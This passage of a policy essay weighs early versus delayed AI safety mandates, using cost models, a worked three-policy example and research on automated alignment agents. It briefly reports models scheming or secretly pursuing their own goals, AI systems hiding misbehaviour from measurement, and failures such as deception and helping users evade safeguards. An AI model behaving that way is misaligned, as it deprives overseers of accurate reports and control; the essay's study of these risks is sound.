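### Progress through research and through use

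Early notice can replace early enforcement if safety techniques improve through research, but not if they improve only through use.

Research alone has produced some safety techniques that reduce capability less. Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, a loss called the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of this loss to training the model to imitate whole answers unlike its own. Its method lets the model write its own answers and concentrates the corrections on the parts that matter for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to a model's early training and reports little loss of general ability. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple and barely reduce capability, so such techniques may spread without a mandate.

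A promising experiment is weak evidence that a safety technique is ready for a mandate, because laboratory results don't always transfer to real products. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one's imperfect supervision. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap that this supervision left. AI agents closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains came from small models and did not carry over to production.

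Firms may also need early customers to make research worthwhile if rivals can copy the result, as in the model by Gerlagh and colleagues. A distant deadline for AI developers might therefore encourage less research than the same deadline for scrubber manufacturers with 20-year patents.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who learns both from use and from the passage of time. It recommends that the regulator cap how far a firm can expand a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a developer might be allowed 100,000 users this quarter and a million next quarter if nothing goes wrong. Among the policies that give the best guarantee against bad outcomes, this is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon, so it avoids the commitment problem.

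The cap also gives researchers more time to make the technology safer. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, and it does so no faster at a large scale than at a small one. The cap doesn't create a market for safety techniques, so this argument for slowing deployment doesn't depend on induced innovation.

### AI systems that do safety research

Even without a mandate, AI could make safety techniques cheaper by doing some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and helping users who try to get around safeguards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small models. A separate program scored the results and rejected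 methods that clearly reduced the models' general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

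This comparison favours the AI agents. They could test and revise their methods, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. The $4 figure excludes the computing used to train the test models. Even so, a regulator can reasonably expect faster progress on failures that already have good tests.

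AI may speed up capability research even more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Competition also draws researchers and AI systems towards capability work.

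The technology gap can widen faster even if AI speeds up progress on riskier and safer designs by the same factor. Suppose riskier designs improve by 20% a year and safer ones by 10%, so the gap grows by about 9% a year. If AI doubles both rates, to 40% and 20%, the gap grows by about 17% a year. To keep the gap's growth at 9%, safer designs would have to improve by about 28% a year, almost three times their original rate.

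Some developers hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one such plan, in which human researchers and AI agents estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. People hand over more of the work as the agents improve. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If the researchers misjudge one generation, its successors may inherit the problem.

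The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had a much easier job because a benchmark showed whether each method worked. AI research is therefore most likely to make techniques cheaper where a reliable test already exists. Even a government that expects AI to solve the problem unaided could usefully fund better tests now.

### Three policies compared

In an invented example, a safety technique costs AI developers $20 million a year and prevents harm worth $8 million a year. If its cost falls by 10% a year, the technique becomes worth using after about nine years. If a binding date makes the cost fall by 40% a year, it becomes worth using after two years, when it costs $7.2 million.

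The regulator can enforce a rule now, announce a rule that begins in two years, or adopt a readiness trigger, which brings the rule into force once the technique costs $8 million a year or less. Each total in the table is ten years of compliance costs plus the harm that still occurs in that time, ignoring interest and research costs. With no rule, the total is $80 million. Bold marks the lowest total in each row.

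| How the cost of the technique changes | Rule now | Date in two years | Readiness trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 40% a year once a binding rule is announced or in force, otherwise 10% | $49.7 million | **$33.7 million** | $79.7 million |
| Falls 40% a year anyway | $49.7 million | **$33.7 million** | **$33.7 million** |
| Falls 40% a year only while developers use the technique, otherwise 10% | **$49.7 million** | $55.8 million | $79.7 million |
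| Falls 10% a year whatever the regulator does | $130.3 million | $108.3 million | **$79.7 million** |
| Responds to a rule in force, but nobody believes the date and the regulator postpones it | **$49.7 million** | $79.7 million | $79.7 million |

When a credible date encourages research, announcing the date is much cheaper than enforcing the rule at once. Developers avoid two years of compliance, which would cost $32 million, and the harm in those years is $16 million. Announcing the date would still be better than having no rule if the extra research cost up to $46 million.

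The trigger does badly in the first row because developers save money by leaving the technique expensive. If outside inventors cut the cost by 20% a year, the trigger's total would be $62 million. If they cut it by 40% a year, the trigger would do as well as the date.

If the cost falls by 40% a year anyway, the date and the trigger both start the rule in the third year. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the Clean Power Plan, an American climate rule that would have cost much less to comply with than the government first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper for other reasons. The trigger has an advantage if the regulator can't predict such progress, because it never forces developers to pay more than the harm is worth. But some rule is still necessary if developers don't suffer the harm themselves.

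A deadline that nobody believes will be enforced encourages no extra research, so when it arrives, the technique still costs $16.2 million a year, twice the harm it prevents. The regulator should enforce the rule if doing so would make the cost fall by 40% a year, because the total over the remaining eight years would be $39.8 million instead of $63.7 million. But compliance would cost more than the harm for the first two of those years, so a government facing an election might postpone the rule again.

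### Arguments for acting early

Carvão (2024) argues in *The Dual Imperative* that containing catastrophic risks will require inventions beyond today's most capable models, and that regulation has to create the incentive for this research. The theory supports this argument most strongly for harms that fall on people other than customers, because the market for safety techniques that prevent them is small without a mandate. It supports a mandate with a credible future date at least as well as one enforced immediately.

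Waiting also becomes more dangerous if a late rule can't undo the harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information about the disease. In the three-policy example, if a dangerous model's weights spread so widely after five years that no rule could stop the harm, a trigger set for the tenth year would take effect too late to prevent it.

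*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes starting early with rewards instead of duties. The rewards include tax credits for safety research, discounts for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and a prestigious national award. Arbel argues that these are politically realistic in the United States and would produce the techniques and tests a later mandate needs. A model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2020) offers some support. In the model, rewarding safe developers can speed up development while keeping it safe, whereas punishing unsafe ones can reduce innovation through over-regulation.

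Large AI companies have plenty of money, but Arbel argues that a tax credit could change what they spend it on. OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%. Arbel compares safety research to treatments for rare diseases, which drug companies neglected until a 1983 American law offered tax credits for them. Arbel suggests dealing with knowledge spillovers by having inventors license safety techniques to rivals at modest, regulated fees.

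In the three-policy example, a successful credit would cut costs by 40% annually, even before any rule existed. A later rule would then cost $33.7 million plus the cost of the credit. The main danger is that companies would claim the credit for ordinary capability research. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that companies already have ample reason to invest in capability and wouldn't risk their reputations for a modest subsidy. But a company could relabel research it was going to do anyway, and taxpayers would then pay without getting any extra safety.

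Arbel's best historical example also shows why, as Arbel accepts, positive incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. American law required seat belts in new cars nine years later, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Sharing the design made a later mandate easier to meet, but it didn't lead every carmaker to act.

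### Arguments for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance", in which governments apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence about AI. It argues that waiting has option value because a detailed rule written too early may ban useful products, fail to address the real dangers and be hard to remove later.

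However, a regulator may be able to announce a mandate and still keep the option of dropping it. Suppose there is an even chance that the harm in the three-policy example isn't real, and everyone will know within two years whether it is. A credible date encourages research, as in the first row of the table, and the regulator can cancel the rule before it takes effect if the harm turns out not to be real.

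| Policy | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Enforce now, and repeal after two years if there is no harm | $40.8 million |
| Say nothing for two years, then announce a date two years ahead if the harm is real | $22.9 million |
| Announce a date two years ahead now, and cancel it if there is no harm | $16.8 million |

Waiting is much better than enforcing the rule at once, as ICLE argues, but announcing a date that the regulator can cancel is better still. Announcing a date loses its advantage over waiting if the extra research costs more than about $12 million, because that money would be wasted half the time, or if the chance of cancellation discourages developers from doing the research.

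ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial space flight. It barred most new safety regulation until 2023 unless a serious incident happened, but required companies to tell passengers about the risks and get their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping the industry grow and giving regulators enough flight data to write better rules. But the government still licensed launches and enforced safety standards for the general public. The precedent therefore supports waiting when customers knowingly accept a risk, but supports it much less when AI could harm people who never agreed to use it.

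*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also advises governments to avoid over-regulating AI now, while spending heavily on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers. These take years to build, so governments that start only once the danger is obvious may be too late to respond well. The European Union's late standards support this concern. Any rule with a future date or a readiness trigger also needs officials who can judge whether a technique works, so the case for building this capacity early is strong under almost every assumption in this debate.

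### How to tell the assumptions apart

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that companies and governments could collect. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, using staff surveys, tests of AI systems on research tasks, and controlled trials, which take more effort. Governments could collect some related figures confidentially, such as how companies divide their computing power.

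| Assumption | Prediction for early rules | Prediction for late rules | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer and riskier designs are substitutes | Research moves to safer designs, and the pressure may be temporary | The gap is wider and switching costs more | Without a rule, riskier designs gain customers and researchers while safer ones fall behind |
| Safety and capability are complements | Developers pay more for research that was coming anyway | Techniques are already cheap | Developers spend a growing share on safety as their systems improve, even where no rule is expected |
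| Techniques improve through research | A credible date lowers costs before enforcement | Costs are low only if somebody has funded the research | Costs fall before many developers use the technique, and laboratory results hold up in products |
| Techniques improve only through use | Early users pay more, but later users pay less | The first users still face high costs | Costs follow the amount of use, not the amount of research |
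| AI research makes safety cheap without a rule | Early enforcement wastes money | Compliance is cheap | AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research, including on failures that are hard to measure |
| AI research widens the technology gap | A rule can move research towards safety before the gap grows | Safer designs have further to catch up | Capability keeps improving faster than safety, and the difference grows as AI does more of the research |
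| Firms doubt the announced date | Little research happens before the date | The regulator faces the same high costs and postpones again | Developers don't hire staff or buy compliance tools as the date approaches |
| Harm is uncertain but reversible | Some early rules turn out to be unnecessary | Rules fit the evidence better | Developers can withdraw a harmful system and repair most of the damage |
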